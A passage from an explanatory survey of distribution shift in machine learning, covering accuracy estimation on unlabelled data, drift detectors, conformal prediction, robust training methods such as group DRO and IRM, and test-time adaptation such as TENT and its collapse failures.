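1. On labelled data from the original distribution, find the confidence threshold that makes the share of examples above it equal the model's accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, 90% of the examples should exceed the threshold.
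2. Count the share of new examples above the same threshold. If 72% exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 72%.

Another method estimates accuracy on the new data from the drop in the model's average confidence. A third uses the rate at which different models agree, because agreement on the original data and agreement on the new data are often linearly related, much as accuracies are. How well each method works depends on the kind of shift. Garg and colleagues proved that without assumptions about the shift, finding a model's accuracy on the new data is as hard as finding the best possible model for it.

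Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods for estimating accuracy on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by estimated accuracy and by true accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models | Methods above 0.7, out of ten |
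|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The confidence threshold exceeded 0.7 on 19 of the 29 datasets, so it is often useful. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had relied on heavily, but no method was reliable across natural shifts.

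Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on the worst groups to shortcuts that models follow with high confidence. In CelebA, models have learned to associate blond hair with women, so they confidently label blond men as not blond. Suppose a model makes this mistake on half of a new batch, but its confidence stays above the threshold on 88% of the images. The method will estimate an accuracy of 88% when the true figure is at most 50%. The methods worked much better when Yu and colleagues tested single categories of object, which weren't tied to a shortcut.

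Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't guarantee a good estimate. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still rank the models perfectly. Such a method is good enough for choosing between models but not for deciding whether any of them is safe to use.

In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) try to rank models by robustness before any new data exist, using statistics of the models' weights. Among models with the same type of architecture and pretraining, the chosen statistic identified the more robust of two models in 92% of pairs. But they selected the statistic separately for each of 15 groups, some with only five models, and the direction of its relationship with robustness reversed between some groups. Parameter count did as well or better in six groups. The method may help in choosing between closely related models,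 but it can't yet replace a test on new data.

### What unlabelled inputs can't reveal

Like testable learning, these methods can't detect pure concept shift. Each one calculates its result from the inputs and from models that haven't changed. If p(x) is the same as before, the result has the same distribution as before, even if the correct answers have changed. An alarm that goes off in 5% of batches when nothing has changed will still go off in 5% of batches after every correct answer has changed.

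This limitation matters in practice. In 2023 Jiashuo Liu and colleagues studied five tabular datasets, in which each row describes something like a person or an accident, and found that changes in p(y|x) were the most common kind of shift. One reason may be that tables leave out much that affects the answer, whereas a photograph usually contains enough to identify the object in it.

If a model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, a random sample of 200 labelled cases will usually detect the fall, because it estimates the new accuracy with a standard error of about 2.8 points. The sample has to be random, because labelling only the cases that users complained about would make the model look worse than it is.

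### Drift detectors

Where labels keep arriving, a drift detector can follow the model's errors. The Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, tracks the error rate p over n predictions and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It records the values p_min and s_min at the point where p + s was lowest, then issues

- a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min
- an alarm when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min.

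If a model has made 100 errors in its first 1,000 predictions, p is 10% and s is 0.95 points, which puts the warning level at 11.9% and the alarm level at 12.8%. If the error rate then suddenly doubles to 20%, the detector will issue a warning after about 110 more labelled predictions and an alarm after about 240. The delay is this long because the average still includes the 1,000 earlier predictions.

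ADWIN, a later method, keeps a window of recent results and splits it at many different points, comparing the older results with the newer ones each time. When the two differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older results. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. A third approach tracks the number of predictions between errors, which can help detect gradual change.

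Drift detectors can respond to concept shift because they use the correct answers, but they can't raise an alarm until those answers arrive. In fraud detection, a customer may dispute a payment within weeks. The answers for Storkey's model, which predicts lung cancer five years ahead, would take five years to arrive, so its developers would need to watch the inputs in the meantime.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy by cause

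After an alarm about errors, a developer still has to find the cause. If the inputs have changed, importance weighting might help, but if the correct answers have changed, the old labels are misleading. With labelled data from before and after the shift, the developer can estimate how much each change contributed to the errors.

In the image classifier from the earlier example, day images made up 80% of the training data and 20% of the images in use. Now suppose that the error on night images also rises, from 25% to 35%, because the correct labels for some of them have changed:

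| | Day | Night | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix, old errors | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| New mix, old errors | 5% | 25% | 21% |
| Old mix, new errors | 5% | 35% | 11% |
| New mix, new errors | 5% | 35% | 29% |

The error has risen by 20 points, but how much of the rise is due to the inputs and how much to the answers depends on which is changed first, and neither order is more correct. The split is 12 points for the inputs and 8 for the answers if the mix of inputs is changed first, or 18 and 2 if the answers are.

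Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky proposed a way round this in 2023. They compare the old and new answers on a shared distribution made up of inputs that are reasonably common in both periods. In this example, it is half day and half night, which gives an error of 15% with the old answers and 20% with the new ones. The loss then has three parts:

- from the old mix to the shared mix, with the old answers: 15 − 9 = 6 points
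- from the old answers to the new ones, on the shared mix: 20 − 15 = 5 points
- from the shared mix to the new mix, with the new answers: 29 − 20 = 9 points

Changed inputs account for 15 points and changed answers for 5. For images or long patient records, the developer can estimate the shared distribution with a classifier that distinguishes old data from new.

The split depends on which inputs the developer has recorded. If night images had become darker while the correct labels stayed the same, the error might also have risen to 35%. A developer who had recorded only "day" or "night" would then wrongly attribute those 5 points to a change in the labels.

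### Calibration under shift

Many of these methods use a model's confidence, so they work best if the confidence means the same thing before and after a shift. Developers often improve calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T chosen on held-out data. With T = 2, logits of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the top probability falls from 98% to 88%.

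That number suits the data the developer used to choose it. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods on increasingly corrupted images and found that calibration generally worsened as the corruption increased. Good calibration on the original distribution didn't guarantee good calibration after the shift. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked best under the shift.

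Robust accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration either. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 CLIP models with 127 other ImageNet models and found that the CLIP models weren't always better calibrated, contrary to an earlier result. The source and amount of training data made a large difference to calibration. Filtering the training data improved accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar images, but not calibration.

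### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even when a model's probabilities are wrong. Its output is a set of possible answers, and the developer chooses how often the set should contain the correct one. For a target of 90%, a common version works as follows:

1. Take 99 labelled examples that the model didn't train on.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
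3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every answer the model gives a probability of at least 15%. When the new example comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and if it is, the set contains the correct answer. A poor model still meets the target, but its sets are larger and less useful.

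The guarantee is an average over all inputs. The sets might contain the correct answer for 95% of adults but only 45% of children. If nine tenths of the patients are adults, the overall figure is 90%. At a clinic where nine tenths of the patients are children, this subpopulation shift lowers the overall figure to 50%.

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift. They weight each calibration score by q(x)/p(x), so scores from inputs that are more common in the new data count for more. The new input also receives a weight, which represents its unknown score. The guarantee holds if the weights are correct.

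This method handles missing data better than a weighted estimate of accuracy does. If only one of 100 calibration images shows a night scene but 80% of the new images do, each night image has a weight of 80, and a new one holds about 44% of the total weight (80 out of 180). Because that exceeds the permitted 10%, the method returns every possible answer. That set is useless to a doctor or driver, but it doesn't make the model's predictions look more certain than they are.

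Weighting can't repair concept shift. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive method in 2021 for cases where the correct answer arrives soon after each prediction. It adjusts the permitted miss rate α after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.1 − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. The adjustments cancel out when there is one miss for every nine successes. Starting from α = 0.1, the average miss rate over 10,000 predictions is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of 10%, however the data change. This guarantee still allows the sets to miss far too often for a while after a sudden shift, as long as later predictions make up for it.

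### How often language models guess

A language model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining. The firm found large differences between leading models. The first figure below comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the other three come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026):

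| Model | Setting | Guessed when it couldn't answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | – | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, a model with a rate of 59% answers about 24 wrongly, and a model with a rate of 4% answers about two wrongly. The rate should be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. It also covers only factual recall. A model that declines to give a date it can't recall may still apply an outdated rule with confidence, because the rule was correct in its training data.

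## Which training methods make a model less sensitive to shift?

A monitor can detect a shift, but it doesn't change the model's predictions. To make models less sensitive to shift, researchers have replaced ERM's average loss with objectives that use extra information about the training examples, such as which hospital supplied an X-ray.

### Coloured digits

One small example shows how the main methods differ. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, tested their method on coloured images of handwritten digits, and Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced that test to two cues. A model has to decide whether a digit is below 5 from its shape and its colour. The training data come from two environments, meaning two sets of conditions:

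| | Shape is right | Colour is right |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Conditions of use | 75% | 10% |

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the two training environments and learns to predict from colour, which is right 85% of the time in training but 10% of the time in use. A rule based on shape would be right 75% of the time in both. The only sign that colour is a shortcut is that its reliability varies between the training environments, and shuffling their data together removes that information.

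### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group the model does worst on:

min_f max_g R_g(f)

Here R_g(f) is the average loss of model f on group g. During training, the algorithm keeps giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss. The method assumes a subpopulation shift, and the developer has to know which group each training example belongs to.

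The success of group DRO depends on how the developer defines the groups. If each environment in the digits example is a group, the model still relies on colour, because colour is right more often than shape even in the worse environment (80% against 75%). If the developer instead forms four groups from the combinations of correct answer and colour, colour is always wrong in two of them. The model then relies on shape, which is right 75% of the time in all four.

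Another problem is that large networks can memorise every training example. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* found that, with standard settings, group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, the celebrity photograph dataset. Training accuracy was almost perfect in every group, so group DRO had no badly fitted group to give more weight. Stopping training early raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 88.3%, but ERM's stayed far lower. On Waterbirds, group DRO with early stopping had a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%, but its average accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 97.3% for ERM with standard settings.

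Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, showed that group DRO is closely related to ordinary training on a suitable mixture of the groups, and argued that the two don't differ substantially in practice. They also warned that if one group is hard for any model, such as photographs from a bad camera, group DRO may lose a lot of accuracy on other groups for a tiny gain on that one. Their remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that a model trained on that group alone can reach. Group DRO can't help if even those separate models aren't good enough.

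### Features that hide their source

Domain-adversarial training, which Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues developed, tries to learn features that don't reveal an example's domain, meaning its source. It trains two classifiers on the same features, one to predict the answer and one to predict the domain:

min_{φ,h} max_d [L_answer(h, φ) − c · L_domain(d, φ)]

The network φ turns an input into features, h predicts the answer from them, and d predicts the domain. Training adjusts d to reduce the domain loss and φ to increase it. The number c sets how much weight training gives to hiding the domain. The method aims to reduce the distance between domains, which is one of the terms in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. CORAL, a simpler related method, matches the averages and covariances of the features across domains.

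Feature-matching methods assume that useful features have the same distribution in every domain. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Given equal numbers of images from each hospital, a classifier could use a feature that perfectly identified those labels to identify the hospital correctly for about 66% of images. To remove all information about the hospital, the network would therefore have to remove some information about the diagnosis. Arjovsky and colleagues criticised feature matching on these grounds.

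Domain-adversarial training can also fail to remove a shortcut. If both colours are equally common in both environments of the digits example, colour alone doesn't reveal the environment, so the network can keep colour in its features. A variant that compares features separately for each correct answer could detect the difference between 90% and 80%.

### One predictor for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features φ on which a single predictor h is the best possible in every training environment e:

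min_{φ,h} Σ_e R_e(h, φ), where h minimises R_e(h, φ) in every e

Suppose the two answers are +1 and −1 and the loss is squared error, so the best prediction from a cue is the average answer for that cue. When colour indicates +1, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the first environment and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the second. No single prediction is best in both, so the constraint rules out colour. When shape indicates +1, the average is 0.5 in both, so IRM keeps shape. Its error in use is 25%, compared with 90% for ERM.

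Now suppose colour is right 90% of the time in both training environments. The best prediction from colour is then 0.8 in both, so colour satisfies the constraint, and IRM keeps it because it lowers the loss. More examples from the same two environments wouldn't help. The developer would need an environment where colour was right at a different rate.

The exact constraint is hard to enforce in a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

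Σ_e [R_e(f) + c · (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²]

The penalty is zero if multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 wouldn't reduce the loss in any environment. This requirement is weaker than the exact method's, and some predictors that use a shortcut meet it. Kamath and colleagues gave an example in which shape is right 90% of the time, while colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and only 10% in use. The exact method uses shape alone and has a loss of 0.18 in use, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for a predictor that meets the weaker requirement. All three give the same yes-or-no answers in this case, so their losses differ only because their confidence differs.

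Limited data can also prevent even the correct predictor from satisfying the exact constraint. In a finite sample, for example, shape might predict the label correctly 74% of the time in one environment and 76% in the other.

### DomainBed

By 2020, papers had reported that many such methods outperformed ERM, but the papers used different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, which contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each experiment trains a model on all but one domain and tests it on the one left out. The study tries 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeats the whole process three times.

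The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021 covers 14 methods and 58,000 trained models. The table gives average accuracies over all seven datasets, and separately for coloured digits:

| Method | All datasets, settings chosen on training domains | All datasets, settings chosen on the test domain | Digits, chosen on training domains | Digits, chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
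| ERM | 66.6% | 68.7% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 67.9% | 52.1% | 61.1% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.1% | 67.7% | 51.5% | 57.0% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 66.9% | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 69.2% | 51.5% | 58.6% |

No method's improvement over ERM was statistically significant. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by almost four points on the five datasets of real images, a larger gain than any specialised method achieved. Many of the methods are equivalent to ERM when their penalty is set to zero, so with careful tuning they should at least come close to it, but surprisingly they rarely did better.

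Choosing the settings is part of the problem. In the two-cue digits example, a model that follows colour scores 85% on held-out examples from the training environments, and a model that follows shape scores 75%. A developer who picks the higher score will discard the model that doesn't rely on the colour shortcut. IRM could do much better than ERM on the digits, but only when the settings were chosen using data from the test domain.

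A developer with labelled data from the test domain could train on them instead of only using them to choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. Another option is to leave out each training domain in turn and choose the settings that work best on the omitted one. This assumes that the test domain differs from the training domains much as they differ from each other. ERM's average accuracy was lower with this method, at 63.2%. CORAL reached 65.0%, an exception to the paper's claim that no method beat ERM by more than one point.

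### New domains and familiar groups on WILDS

WILDS, Koh and colleagues' collection of real datasets, includes both new domains and familiar groups in new proportions:

| Task | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detection, accuracy at a new hospital | 70.3% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 59.5% |
| Toxic comments, accuracy on the worst group | 56.0% | 70.0% | 66.3% | 65.6% |

The tumour results varied by six points or more between random seeds, so the ranking is unreliable, but there is no sign that the specialised methods helped. All of them helped on the comments, where each group consisted of comments that mention a particular kind of person. All of these groups occurred in training, as group DRO assumes. But giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight achieved most of the gain without group DRO, raising worst-group accuracy to 69.2%.

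### Different shifts, and several at once

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained over 85,000 models to compare 19 methods under three kinds of shift:

- When a cue such as colour went with the answer in training but not in the test, the best method was learned augmentation, in which a second network translates images from one colour to another.
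- When some conditions were rare in training, pretraining did best.
- When some conditions were missing from training, pretraining and standard image augmentation did best.

Domain-adversarial training was generally the best of the more complex methods, but it rarely did much better than simple augmentation. Results also varied between datasets, with random colour changes essential on two sets of artificial images but harmful on tissue slides. Unlike the DomainBed study, Wiles and colleagues concluded that there had been progress over ERM. The two findings are compatible because the progress came mostly from pretraining and augmentation, both of which the DomainBed study had used with ERM on real images.

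Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested combinations of these shifts by training over 100,000 models with 26 methods. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but adding another shift to a misleading cue made little difference, because the cue had already done most of the damage. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others. The average results on three WILDS datasets (wildlife, satellite images and tumours) were:

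| Method | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ResNet-18 | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation, average of four kinds | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Group DRO | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 39.5% | 57.9% |

Jeon and colleagues report that augmentation works best overall, but on the real datasets it beat ordinary training only when the network was pretrained. A pretrained vision transformer with ordinary training scored 70.9%, slightly higher than every specialised method.

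In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods for models that combine video, sound and other signals. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal. That fits their sentiment-analysis results, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but understates the gains on some other tasks. For recognising actions in an unfamiliar kitchen from video and sound, the specialised method MBCD scored 64.9% and ERM 59.8%. For diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%.

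However, MBCD came last on motor faults, below ERM, so a developer couldn't have relied on its success in kitchens. Models trained on the new operating conditions themselves scored 99.9%, which shows how much the other models could still improve. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (September 2026) found no training objective that significantly beat ERM overall at recognising activities from phone sensors. Several objectives did significantly worse than ERM in one of the paper's two settings.

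### Balancing groups and retraining the last layer

Corrections that use less compute keep the training objective unchanged and change the data or only part of the network. Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reported in 2022 that discarding examples until all groups are the same size works about as well as group DRO on several datasets. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images.

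Polina Kirichenko and colleagues showed in the same year that developers often need to retrain only the last layer. A network that relies on the background may still have learned features of the bird but give them too little weight in its last layer. The developer freezes the other layers, computes the features for a small set of images with equal numbers from each group, and fits a logistic regression to those features.

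A third option, from *Just Train Twice*, is to train a model briefly, find the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model with more weight on those examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after each correction. MultiNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

| Correction | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 60.0% → 86.0% | 41.1% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |
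| Equal group sizes | 85.5% → 89.1% | 79.7% → 85.6% | 67.6% → 68.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% | 65.9% → 74.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6% → 86.7% | 47.2% → 81.1% | 67.9% → 72.6% |

The starting figures are all for ERM, but on Waterbirds they range from 60.0% to 85.5%. Much of the difference seems to arise because Idrissi and colleagues chose ERM's settings by worst-group accuracy. Some of the large gains in the table therefore probably reflect a poorly tuned baseline. On the toxic comments from WILDS, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%, about the same as group DRO, which uses far more compute.

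Retraining the last layer can't help if the features don't separate the classes in the new conditions. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) lists this as one of four ways in which methods for unfamiliar domains fail. Another is a last layer that doesn't suit every environment.

### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

Fine-tuning makes a pretrained model less robust partly because the new last layer usually starts with random weights, which cause large errors early in training. Correcting these errors changes the features for inputs like the fine-tuning examples but changes them little for other inputs, so the new last layer no longer suits those other inputs. In 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues proposed training the last layer first, with the rest of the network frozen, and then fine-tuning everything. Averaged over ten shifted test sets, including satellite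 images from WILDS, accuracy was 59.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.9% with the two-step method, which was also slightly more accurate on the original distribution.

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found a correction that requires no further training. They average each weight of the pretrained model, θ₀, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The result is a single model, so it costs no more to run than either of the originals. With α = 0.5, a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet gave these results:

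| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat the other two on both measures. On WILDS, averaging improved results under shift over fine-tuning alone by 3.5 points for satellite images and 6.2 points for wildlife photographs.

Developers can also average a model's weights from different points in a single training run. Junbum Cha and colleagues did this in 2021 and raised ERM's average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets from 64.2% to 66.9%. No specialised method had improved on ERM by as much in the main DomainBed comparison.

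### Knowing the groups in advance

Many of these methods arguably still require developers to anticipate conditions, which learning was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer who divides bird images by background must already suspect that the background is a shortcut. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by the group labels they need. Group DRO needs them for the whole training set, while last-layer retraining and *Just Train Twice* need them only for a smaller validation set. Other methods try to discover the groups, for example by clustering the network's features.

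Even these methods may need some group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use group information to select the final model. Selecting a model this way can work badly when groups are small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) had only two validation examples per minority group in some tests, so each such group's measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. For some of its datasets, software couldn't infer group labels that were good enough to use.

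Correct group labels don't protect a model against changes within a group. Group DRO's guarantee covers changes in the proportion of water birds on land, but not a new species of water bird. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) therefore builds versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the distribution within the minority group shifts.

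Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and domain-adversarial training require less foresight from the developer, who doesn't have to name the shortcut and needs only the source of each example, which a hospital records anyway. However, the shortcut's effect has to differ between sources in a way the method can detect. On real images, neither method has reliably beaten empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

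Class balancing needs no group labels. Neither does choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class, which Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found in 2023 works surprisingly well. This choice can still miss a small group inside a class that the model otherwise handles well. Weight averaging and two-step fine-tuning also need no group labels, but they depend on a pretrained model that already copes with the new conditions. They mainly preserve its robustness, so a developer can't count on them to remove a shortcut that predicts well throughout the fine-tuning data.

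Słowik and Bottou accept that developers will miss some groups. They recommend a trial deployment in which developers examine the cases with the lowest accuracy, add any overlooked group to the training data and repeat the process. This can find groups that nobody foresaw, but only after the model has made mistakes on them.

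## Can a model be corrected after it is deployed?

The trial deployment that Słowik and Bottou recommend needs people to examine and label the failures. That takes time, but a car that drives into fog has to cope immediately. Several methods therefore adjust a running model using only the new inputs.

### New statistics for new images

The cheapest adjustment changes the normalisation layers that many image networks contain. For each feature, such a layer computes

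z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

where z is the feature's value, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. With batch normalisation, a common kind, a network in use normally keeps the μ and σ of its training images.

Suppose a feature that responds to edges has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clear photographs. A strong edge gives a value of 4, which the layer normalises to (4 − 2)/1 = 2 (leaving out γ and β). Fog lowers the contrast, so the mean falls to 1, the standard deviation to 0.25, and the same edge gives 1.5. Normalising this with the clear-photograph statistics gives (1.5 − 2)/1 = −0.5, as if there were no edge. Using statistics from the foggy images gives (1.5 − 1)/0.25 = 2, as before.

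In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues recomputed networks' batch-normalisation statistics on ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of artificial corruption to ImageNet's test images. Using all the images with the same corruption raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Batches of eight images raised it to 48.6% when the new statistics were blended with the old ones to reduce noise. Two networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images did not improve, perhaps because those images already covered more varied conditions.

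### Training on the model's own confidence

TENT, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*, also adjusts γ and β. It lowers the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.33 for a 90–10 one, so lower entropy means more confidence. For each batch of new images, TENT does the following:

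1. Compute μ and σ from the batch at every normalisation layer.
2. Predict the answers and calculate their average entropy.
3. Change γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, leaving over 99% of the network's parameters alone.
4. Use the changed values for the next batch.

Confident predictions are right more often than less confident ones, so the hope is that the clear cases will help the model classify similar unclear ones correctly.

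Test-time training, which Yu Sun and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a side task instead. During ordinary training, the network learns both to classify images and to tell how far an image has been rotated. When it is given a new image, software rotates copies of the image by known amounts and uses them to train the layers that both tasks share. The network then classifies the image. The side task has to make sense in the new conditions, so rotation would be a poor choice for tissue slides, which have no right way up.

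Wang and colleagues compared the methods on small photographs with the heaviest corruption:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% |
| New statistics only | 17.3% |
| Test-time training with a side task | 17.5% |
| TENT | 14.3% |

Most of TENT's gain came from the new statistics. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, TENT didn't help. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, TENT raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

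### How adaptation goes wrong

For a yes-or-no model with score s and probability p of "yes", one step of entropy minimisation changes the score in proportion to s·p(1 − p). This moves the score further from zero, making the model more confident in its current answer, whether or not that answer is right. If most of the model's answers on the new data are wrong, as they were for the house numbers, most of these steps reinforce errors.

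The composition of the batches matters too. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, gave TENT heavily corrupted images one at a time, and then in larger batches sorted by class:

| Network | No adaptation | TENT, one at a time | TENT, sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with batch normalisation | 18.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 30.6% | 21.5% | 22.0% |
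| Vision transformer with layer normalisation | 29.9% | 47.7% | 47.3% |

With a thousand classes, chance accuracy is 0.1%. If every image in a batch shows a cat, subtracting the batch's mean removes much of what identifies a cat. Group and layer normalisation avoid this problem by calculating their statistics within each image, but TENT still made the second network worse.

That network suffered from collapse, in which a model comes to give nearly every input the same answer. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, traced collapse to a skew that is present before adaptation starts. They recorded how often a model predicted a class before and after entropy minimisation:

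| New data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides from one new hospital | Tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Slides from another new hospital | Tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet photographs with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Fog probably makes many scenes look like geysers. All the images share the same γ and β, so each step that raises the model's confidence in its many "geyser" answers also pushes other foggy images towards "geyser", and the skew grows with each step. At the second hospital, the adapted model would have missed every tumour while its confidence was high.

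Nielen and colleagues prevent this collapse by giving each predicted class equal weight in the entropy loss. That suits their slides, half of which show tumours. But in a screening clinic where 2% of patients are ill, a model that almost always predicts "healthy" may be right, and without labels there is no way to tell whether it is right or starting to collapse.

A model can also lower its entropy without any benefit. *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that enlarging all the logits does this, raising confidence without changing any answer. Errors also accumulate over long periods, and one remedy is to restore the original weights about every thousand steps. *RDumb++* (2026) objects that resetting on a fixed schedule may discard useful adaptation or happen only after the model has collapsed. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) instead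 reset only part of the model, when the risk of collapse seems high.

MEMO, from Zhang's thesis *Adaptation Based Approaches to Distribution Shift Problems* (2021), makes altered copies of a single image and trains the model to give them all the same confident answer. It restores the weights after every image, so errors can't accumulate. In Niu and colleagues' tests, it raised the first network's accuracy from 18.0% to about 24%, whatever the order of the images. But it took over 15 hours to process 50,000 images, compared with under two minutes for TENT.

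### Training on a single puzzle

A model can adapt more reliably if the new problem comes with some correct answers. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC benchmarks, shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained a language model separately on each puzzle:

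1. Hide one of the example pairs and make it a practice question, with the other pairs in the prompt. Repeat for each pair.
2. Create more practice questions by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids.
3. Train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, on these questions.
4. Solve several transformed versions of the real question, undo the transformations and take a vote.

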